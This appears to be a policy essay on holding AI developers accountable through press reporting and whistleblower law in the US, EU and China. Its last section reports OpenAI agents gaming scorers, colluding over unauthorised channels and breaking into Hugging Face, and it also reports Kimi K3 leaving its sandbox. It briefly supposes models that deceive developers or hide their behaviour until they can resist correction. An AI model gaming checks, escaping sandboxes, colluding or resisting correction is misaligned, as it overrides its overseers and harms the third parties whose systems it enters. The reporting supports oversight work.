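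The third case followed the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI employees had reviewed the conversations on the killer's banned account and decided against calling the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa and found its procedures inadequate. That same week, according to The Logic, OpenAI promised stronger procedures and admitted that under them it would have reported the account. It also promised a direct line to Canadian police.

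The Journal's reporting didn't cause all of these changes. OpenAI told Solomon in a letter that it had loosened its criteria for calling the police "several months ago", before the story ran, Global News reports. The reporting, which came only after the shooting, seems to have produced the direct line and the public promises, but perhaps not the most important change, the looser criteria.

Press reports sometimes lead to no visible change in a developer's practices. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days. Some testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. For the new o3 model, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made it more efficient, and released o3 a few days later. There is no public sign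 that it gave later testers more time. Within a week of the story, it also revised its safety framework to allow it to relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

The difference may be due to how hard each problem was to fix. Meta could delete a few paragraphs that would appal any parent. OpenAI would have had to delay a product in a competitive market, over a problem that few of its customers understood. If so, press pressure works best on scandals that are easy to fix and that everybody can understand, and longer testing for dangerous capabilities meets neither condition. Four cases can't establish this, and nobody seems to have counted how often reporting on AI developers leads to nothing. Reporting has also had success with employment practices, as when OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements after Vox exposed them in May 2024.

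### What Chinese media can publish

Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, and the United States 57th. In China, Communist Party officials can order an outlet to drop a subject, and private news sites are not allowed to do their own reporting on politics. A survey by researchers at Sun Yat-sen University found that the number of investigative journalists in China roughly halved between 2011 and 2017, to about 175.

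Chinese law gives officials broad discretion to punish journalists after a story is published. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, describe security laws that criminalise a broad range of speech that could threaten the Party's hold on power, and vague terms such as "social order" that courts and officials interpret widely. In their comparison of six major AI powers' rules on what AI systems and their users may express, the United States ranks first and China last. The comparison does not cover the freedom to investigate AI companies, but the same security laws also apply to reporters.

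Vague rules discourage even speech that they don't forbid. In autumn 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China ran a two-month campaign against online content that "maliciously incites" pessimism and anxiety. Several very popular influencers lost their accounts on multiple platforms, for reasons that China Digital Times describes as not entirely clear. One of them, the university-entrance adviser Zhang Xuefeng, was removed only temporarily, according to Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025). A blogger who wants to warn that AI will destroy jobs or kill people can't know beforehand whether the warning will be treated as malicious incitement.

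Chinese business media have more freedom than political reporters. In late 2025, a self-driving test car from Hello, a bike-sharing company, ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province. The financial magazine Caixin reported that industry insiders considered it China's first serious accident involving a self-driving car. Another outlet, Jiemian, found that the company had been in a collision two weeks earlier, and quoted an insider who doubted that a business founded six months before could have gathered enough road data to drive safely. China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, presents the case as evidence that companies put growth before safety. It is also evidence that Chinese reporters can expose companies that do so. But the accident happened on a public street, and Hello is not a national champion in AI. Mainland media do not seem to have published a comparable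 investigation of DeepSeek's or Huawei's internal safety decisions.

Foreign newspapers can't easily fill the gap. A newspaper can investigate a developer from another country, as the Financial Times did with OpenAI from London, but it needs sources who are willing to talk. China's counter-espionage law, which the legislature widened in 2023, covers any documents "related to national security and interests". An engineer in Hangzhou who passes test results to a foreign reporter therefore takes a much bigger risk than one in San Francisco.

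Chinese media can more safely cover a problem that someone abroad has already disclosed. The American firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left its sandbox during a test the firm ran with software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Four days later, 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) competently examined the incident for Chinese readers. Its reporter asked Moonshot for comment, but the company declined. The article included Frontier Security's charge that the model lacked internal safeguards, and the institute's reply that the firm had set up the software wrongly and that its account was irresponsible. It also stressed that Chinese models are much weaker at hacking than American ones.

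Developers disclose some problems in their own technical papers. In its report on Kimi K3, published eleven days before the Frontier Security story, Moonshot warned that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat on their tasks. It also reported that agents had repeatedly crashed the system in early experiments. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". Such papers are useful to other engineers, but the company chooses what goes into them.

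### The Pangu posts

The best-known leak from a Chinese AI laboratory concerns Huawei's Pangu models. At the end of June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which it called the first large-scale model built entirely on its own Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The use of Chinese chips made the model a matter of national pride, since American export controls are meant to keep China dependent on foreign ones.

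On 4 July, someone using the name HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, an American-owned site for sharing code. HonestAGI claimed a correlation of 0.927 between certain parameters of the Huawei model and those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and suggested that Huawei had copied Qwen. Huawei's code also contained a leftover copyright notice naming the Qwen team. Huawei denied the charge the next day, saying that it had trained the model from scratch and that the notice reflected normal use of open-source code. The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, but argument continued on Chinese forums, where some commenters objected that the statistical method was too crude to prove copying (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*).

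A day or so later, a person claiming to work on the Pangu team published a long account that other users copied to Chinese forums. *盘古之殇* (hw-whistleblower, 2025), roughly "the sorrow of Pangu", alleged that a separate group at Huawei had repeatedly taken rivals' models, trained them a little further and presented them as its own. One model supposedly had 82 layers and code that still used the name Qwen, although the Huawei version it was said to descend from had 107 layers. The author had heard that colleagues wanted to report this inside the company but managers stopped them.

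Nobody has publicly verified these allegations, which is hard to do without internal records. The post's author was afraid to attach any in case Huawei's information security staff traced them, and promised to post daily as proof of being safe. Reuters, by contrast, had Meta's actual document, so Meta had little choice but to confirm it. When employees can't safely provide evidence, a company can survive their allegations by denying them.

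The Pangu affair reached at most the second of the four steps of accountability. Outsiders noticed something suspicious, but only because Huawei had released the weights, and the public heard about it. No known sanction followed. The head of Huawei's AI laboratory resigned in March 2026, which Digitimes reports revived interest in the controversy, but no public evidence shows that the posts caused the resignation. The allegations concern honesty about a model's origins, not a danger to anyone. An engineer who knew that a developer had hidden a failed safety test would face the same obstacles, probably with higher stakes.

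### The Chinese debate on AI risk

Chinese readers hear about the possibility that AI could kill everyone. In September 2026, the state-run site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within a decade (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). But these were American researchers discussing an American company. When Amodei called for a slower pace that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed his call as "fearmongering" and state media called it a Cold War tactic.

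Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that the United States and China are debating different things. She writes for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that works to help the United States compete with China in technology. In her account, Americans weigh safety against speed and ask how much evidence a developer should need before it releases a model, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. Chinese officials want AI to spread quickly through the economy but worry that it could weaken the Party's control of information and social order.

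Her main evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with threats to political security, such as hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing down. Lee says Chen's ministry and the internet regulator favor control, while the planning and industry ministries favor speed. The government wants use of AI agents and similar products to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, which gives local officials a strong reason to promote them.

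Lee also finds a smaller group worried about frontier risks, including researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. She thinks this group has much less influence than the security and industrial agencies. The Chinese word *anquan* further blurs the issue because it means both safety and security. Lee also asks whose control Xi Jinping means when he calls for AI to stay under human control.

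Her distinction is useful but perhaps too neat. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the internet regulator's own website had already explained the principle of "preventing loss of control" as a guard against threats to human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers the November warning in *Qiushi* the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Others read the warning as the journal's own opinion, and it did not call for a slowdown either.

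Chinese company leaders talk more openly about their ambitions than about the dangers. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether Chinese models are advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers describe. Thorbecke writes that Xu suggested Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel those risks too. Lee's simpler explanation for the leaders' reticence is that a banned political answer can damage a Chinese company's business now, so companies give less attention to a catastrophe that may come years later.

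At least one Chinese journalist, 陈, has criticized this quiet in print, observing that few employees of Chinese developers leave with public warnings and few technical teams volunteer what harm their models might do. 陈 praises China for turning vague fears into specific duties, but says outsiders struggle to verify what companies actually do, and calls this the system's blind spot. 陈 also criticizes America, where anyone can define the risk and perhaps nobody is responsible for the result. So a frank general debate about AI risk can exist under censorship, but accountability requires the narrower freedom to report that a particular company failed a particular test.

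### Famines, accident counts and the 737 MAX

Social scientists have tested similar claims on older dangers. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. India's last great famine, in Bengal in 1943, happened under British rule, and Indian governments have prevented famine since independence despite severe droughts. In China, close to 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961. Newspapers could not report the hunger, and local officials competed to claim big harvests. Censorship left the government itself so misinformed that, at the worst point, Sen writes, it believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did. Critics have since pointed to deadly food crises in democracies, such as Niger in 2005, so the rule may have exceptions.

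Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found evidence for the mechanism within a single democracy. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), they examined whether the governments of 16 large Indian states distributed more food when harvests failed between 1958 and 1992. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10 percent fall in food production was associated with a 1 percent rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the rise was 2.28 percent. Newspapers in local languages accounted for the effect, presumably because they covered local suffering and local voters read them. States with more newspapers may also have differed in other ways, but all of them had the same national constitution, so the effect is less likely to be due to democracy in general rather than the press.

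China, which lacks a free press, has tried to reduce accidental deaths by setting targets for officials. From 2004, the central government gave each province annual ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. Official figures for such deaths fell from about 137,000 in 2004 to 72,000 in 2012. But in a 2017 study, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that many provincial counts landed just below the ceiling and far fewer just above it. Unaltered counts would not cluster this way, so officials were apparently adjusting the numbers. Some of the decline may still be real, since reported deaths fell further where provinces also gave city officials safety incentives.

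Fisman and Wang's earlier study, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), compared Chinese companies in dangerous industries. Companies with a senior executive who had held a high government post had worker death rates two to three times those of other companies. Inspectors recorded fewer major safety violations at the connected companies than at others, except in years with a fatal accident, when they recorded as many. Connections apparently let a company skip precautions until somebody died. Leading AI developers are among the companies that Chinese officials most want to succeed, so they could well receive the same leniency.

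US officials also waited too long in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, a new 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual. American newspapers reported this omission within about two weeks, but the aircraft kept flying. In December, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the public didn't learn of this estimate until a year later.

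By early March 2019, Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times had found serious flaws in Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS, and he asked the company and the regulator to respond. Four days later, before he published, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing another 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, two days before the United States did. The prosecutions, investor settlements and congressional hearings came afterwards.

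The American press detected and disclosed part of the problem after the first crash. The third step failed because neither the regulator nor the airlines grounded the aircraft based on what they knew. China's quick decision to ground it is some evidence for administrative control, although grounding a foreign manufacturer's aircraft is politically much easier than stopping a domestic champion.

### Dangers that give no small first disaster

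Sen himself recognized that press scrutiny has limits. *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), which he wrote with Jean Drèze, compares India's ordinary death rate of about 12 per thousand people a year with China's rate of 7. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year, or about 31 million over eight years, more than China's famine had killed. Indian newspapers could force a government to feed the starving, but they had not forced it to deal with everyday malnutrition and disease, which are less newsworthy than famine.

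Some AI dangers may be even harder for journalists to document. If a model deceives its developer inside the company's computers, reporters will have no bereaved relatives to interview, and the model's behaviour may look like ordinary software errors. A capable system might also behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction, leaving reporters no smaller accident to investigate first.

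This weakens the case for democracies more if fewer catastrophes would be preceded by a smaller, visible accident. Suppose press coverage of such an accident would lead to an effective correction half the time in the United States and a tenth of the time in China. These figures are invented, but they are generous to the American press. If 80 in every 100 potential catastrophes came after a visible accident, coverage would prevent 40 in the United States and 8 in China. If only 10 did, it would prevent 5 and 1. The American press would still be five times as effective, but its advantage would shrink from 32 catastrophes prevented to 4.

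The incidents of 2026 suggest that at least some warnings do come. 每日经济新闻 reports that after agents from American developers broke into outside systems that summer, 29 members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic to demand explanations. But those letters concerned events the companies had made public, and California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose other incidents. When a company doesn't disclose a failure, reporters depend on people with inside access. Reuters needed Meta's document, and the Financial Times needed testers willing to describe how little time they had.

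## Protection for employees who speak out

The testers who told the Financial Times about shrinking deadlines knew of the problem because testing was their job. Employees work with models before the public can, and they see when tests fail, when managers overrule warnings and when nobody runs a test. Outsiders have particular trouble spotting skipped tests, because they can't distinguish them from tests whose results the developer chose not to publish.

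### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often employees expose wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices such frauds, 7 percent. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24 percent.

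Employees are therefore an important source, but far from the only one. The study may undercount them, because a case would be credited to the press if an employee had secretly tipped off a reporter. Frontier AI probably depends on its employees more than most industries do, because its regulators are new and compulsory audits have not begun.

The study also looked at what makes employees come forward. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, and a federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. However, 82 percent of the employees who gave their names alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

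In 2002, Congress tried to reduce the harm whistleblowers suffer by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had any effect, though their data end only two years later. How officials applied the law may partly explain this. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company.

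### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had earned, according to Vox's Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused. He stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

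OpenAI backed down after Vox published its story. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause but should have, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that, within days, Vox obtained documents suggesting he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat.

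Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat alone could keep people quiet. A former employee with millions of dollars at stake had little reason to find out whether OpenAI would act on it. Press coverage, not a court or regulator, made the company back down.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed.

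The letter's supporters made few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. But it adds that the employees' agreements may have stopped them from saying more.

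Ordinary whistleblower law gave the signatories little help. It mostly protects people who report illegal activity, and they complained that many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated". In 2024, no American statute required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so an employee who reported a missing test would have needed to identify another violation, such as a false statement to investors.

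Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not know either. That uncertainty is enough to make some of them cautious about speaking out.

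### What California protects

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers that break no law. This protection applies only to a "covered employee", defined on FindLaw as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A court may have to decide whether the term includes everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team.

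A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger must meet the act's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these conditions exclude a cyberattack that a person directs, however large.

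According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. This clause doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, except that an executive accused in a report doesn't see it.

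Employees who don't work on safety have an older right, under California's general labour law, to report violations to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 made this right much more useful by turning many of a developer's promises into legal duties. According to LawAI, any employee can now report misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a missing incident report, or a failure to follow the published safety framework, such as skipping a test the company had promised to run.

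If the company retaliates, the employee only has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can stop the retaliation while the case continues and order the company to pay her lawyers' fees if she wins.

The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation, which is too little to deter a large one. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat, but it is unclear how much she could win. LawAI expects her to be entitled to damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages.

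Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors, officers and board members. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, removed these groups and restricted what employees could report, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Leaving out contractors is a serious omission because developers often hire them to try to make models misbehave. Outside evaluation organisations are also unprotected, although Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* describes them as the best placed to oversee models.

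Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the final version by saying that protecting too many people would tempt some to use the law unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Wiener, the bill's author, also defended it, calling it a bold step because it protects reports about practices that may not be illegal. The San Francisco Public Press counters that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways have protected such reports for years, including those made by contractors.

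SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to the press. Leaving out contractors therefore does little to keep secrets from competitors, which weakens Gandhi's concern about trade secrets. The law also offers some protection before harm occurs, although the Public Press claims it offers none. A covered employee can warn of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and anyone on the staff can report a breach of the safety framework before an accident.

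The threshold is a more serious weakness. An employee who expects a model to kill 20 people can't use the clause on catastrophic risk, and few people could confidently say whether an untested model might kill 20 or 200. New York chose to rely on its existing whistleblower law, which protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without requiring a minimum number of victims.

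A protected report may also achieve nothing. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could therefore complete the second step of accountability, disclosure, without anyone having the power to carry out the third step.

### The federal bill

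A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would fix several of these problems. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security to a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. That standard is close to New York's. Someone fired for speaking out could get her job back, with double back pay and compensation, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration.

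Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps in it:

- It protects a report of danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond", which gives almost any company that did something a defence.
- It covers violations of federal law but not of state law, although the three American laws written for frontier developers are all state laws.
- It leaves out researchers at independent evaluation organisations that test a model without being the developer's contractors.
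- It doesn't clearly stop a company from cancelling an employee's equity or interfering with her visa.

The bill also wouldn't punish a developer just for writing an agreement like OpenAI's. It would make the agreement unenforceable against someone who had already made a protected report, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that many people never make a report because they don't know such agreements are unenforceable. The SEC has dealt with the same problem in finance by treating the agreement itself as a violation. It brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

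The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a text.

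Other federal proposals could leave employees worse off. The draft Great American AI Act includes whistleblower protections but might override the three state laws on frontier AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would also override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without Grassley's protections, Californians could lose some of their SB 53 protections without gaining federal ones.

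### The European directive and the AI Office's channel

The European Union's general Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019 and has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, as well as a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but an employee can go straight to the authorities. If the company then punishes her, it must prove that it had another reason.

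The directive also protects some people who go to the press. An employee can speak publicly if she has told the authorities and they haven't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. She doesn't have to wait if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. She can also reveal trade secrets if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the breach.

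The main limit of the EU's whistleblower directive is that it covers only breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats the purpose of that law, not dangers in general. A warning about a model that a company uses only internally may therefore fall outside the directive, since the AI Act barely covers that stage. National governments also have to write the directive into their own laws, and several were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five countries to pay penalties for the delay, including €34 million from Germany.

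The AI Office opened a reporting channel for AI Act breaches in November 2025, about eight months before the EU Whistleblower Directive began protecting people who report such breaches. The channel accepts anonymous, encrypted messages in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions. The Commission doesn't seem to have published any figures on its use, so it is unclear whether developers' employees trust it.

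An engineer in San Francisco can write to the EU's AI Office about a model that the AI Act covers. But if her employer fires her for it, a European authority has no practical way to get her job back. Employees' protection from retaliation therefore depends largely on the law of the developer's home country, even when they report to a regulator in another country where the model is sold.

### Rewards and secrecy in China

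China pays people to report safety hazards. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers such rewards. Under China's workplace safety rules from 2018, a person who reports a serious hazard or violation can receive 15 percent of the resulting fine, with a minimum of 3,000 yuan (about $400) and a maximum of 300,000 yuan (about $42,000). Officials must keep the person's identity confidential, and rules from 2020 provide for higher rewards for reports from a company's own employees. China's Work Safety Law also forbids companies to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting a safety problem. The market regulator has a separate scheme, mainly for offences such as selling unsafe food, medicine or equipment, that pays up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000).

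Judging by the American fraud study, rewards are a sensible idea. But China designed these schemes for mines, factories and shops, and a missing AI test probably would not count as a workplace hazard. The Interim Measures for generative AI let users complain to regulators about a service that breaks the rules, but they offer no reward and no specific protection for a developer's employees.

All these routes lead to the state, which can then decide whether anyone else learns of the problem. This may work well when officials want to fix the problem, but if they would rather hide it, they can target the person who speaks out. In December 2019, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat group about patients with a SARS-like illness, and the police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. They withdrew the reprimand in March 2020, after he had died of COVID-19.

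Chinese secrecy law makes it dangerous for employees to take concerns outside official channels. Leaking trade secrets can bring up to ten years in prison, and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, China's main trade-secrets statute, has no express exception for whistleblowers. Giving state secrets to someone abroad can bring a life sentence. An engineer can't always know what counts as a state secret, because officials sometimes classify information after it has been shared. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of an oil-industry database that officials had classified only after the sale.

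No employee at a Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have used an official scheme to report a safety problem. Reports are confidential, so some employees may have done so without the public knowing. The best-known disclosure, a set of anonymous posts about Huawei's Pangu models, concerned copying rather than safety.

### One skipped test in three cities

Suppose Heron's developer promised in its published framework to test whether each model could help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer discovers that her managers skipped the test to meet the launch date.

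An employee in San Francisco can report a breach of her company's safety framework to the attorney general whatever her job is, because the breach also violates SB 53. A 2016 federal law also lets her disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. If the company fires her for reporting it, she has a good case, but it may take years to resolve, and her equity could be in doubt until then.

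Her position is much weaker if the company never promised the test. To be protected, she must then work in a safety role and have reasonable cause to believe that Heron poses a catastrophic risk, but the skipped test would have provided the best evidence of that risk. If she turns to a newspaper, the First Amendment protects the paper's right to publish, but the company can still fire her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

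If she works in Paris and Heron is on the European market, she can report the missing test to the AI Office, because the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. If the authorities do nothing for three months, she can go to *Le Monde*, and the company can't lawfully dismiss her for it. The main risk is to her career, because Europe has few frontier developers and the others may not want to hire her.

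In Hangzhou, she would struggle to name a binding rule the company had broken, because the filing doesn't require a test for biological weapons and Framework 3.0 is only guidance. She could still write to the Cyberspace Administration. If it took her seriously, it might stop the launch within days, probably faster than California's attorney general could get a court order. If it ignored her, she could petition a higher office. Giving the test records to a Chinese reporter could lead to a prosecution over trade secrets, and giving them to a foreign one, to a charge of leaking state secrets.

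## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, and OpenAI announced it. No whistleblower or reporter seems to have exposed it. OpenAI, outside investigators and the state of California have since published enough to follow the incident through detection, disclosure, sanction and correction.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It explains that perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and that agents stuck on one looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from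 each other found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it went beyond their task. They apparently wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Most of all, they wanted to fool a check on how they had obtained their answers, but there was apparently no such check.

About 95 percent of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the already public GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual filters against hacking switched off. Rules that apply when a model is launched would therefore not have covered most of the agents.

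The known damage was small. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

### Who noticed and who told the public

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before Hugging Face did. Its models had been breaking out of their test environments for weeks, and the company missed or failed to act on the signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. But the California Attorney General says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it, days after the attack. Between 13 and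 19 July, agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, ten days after it began. No disclosure rule required the announcement, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The company deserves some credit for making it, though silence would have gained it little, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and was free to publish whatever it liked.

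OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to spend six days at its offices. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The only independent investigators therefore had no mandate to judge how OpenAI corrected the problem.

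OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says so. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed to read some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It had to rely for much of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

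METR admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some of its editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI was fairly generous with access. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice and gave it a much larger set of transcripts.

METR has since argued for deeper investigations. The Decoder reports that investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes, and that this work could take weeks or months. American air-crash investigators can do this kind of work without an airline's invitation, but no American agency has that job for AI.

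California also needed no invitation to investigate. It announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI sent back little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

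Even so, the state learned of incidents that the public had not known about. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and "lost control" could include trivial cases as well as serious ones. OpenAI may have published the worst, but the state says that OpenAI refused to describe the full set, so outsiders can't check.

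### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on two legal grounds.

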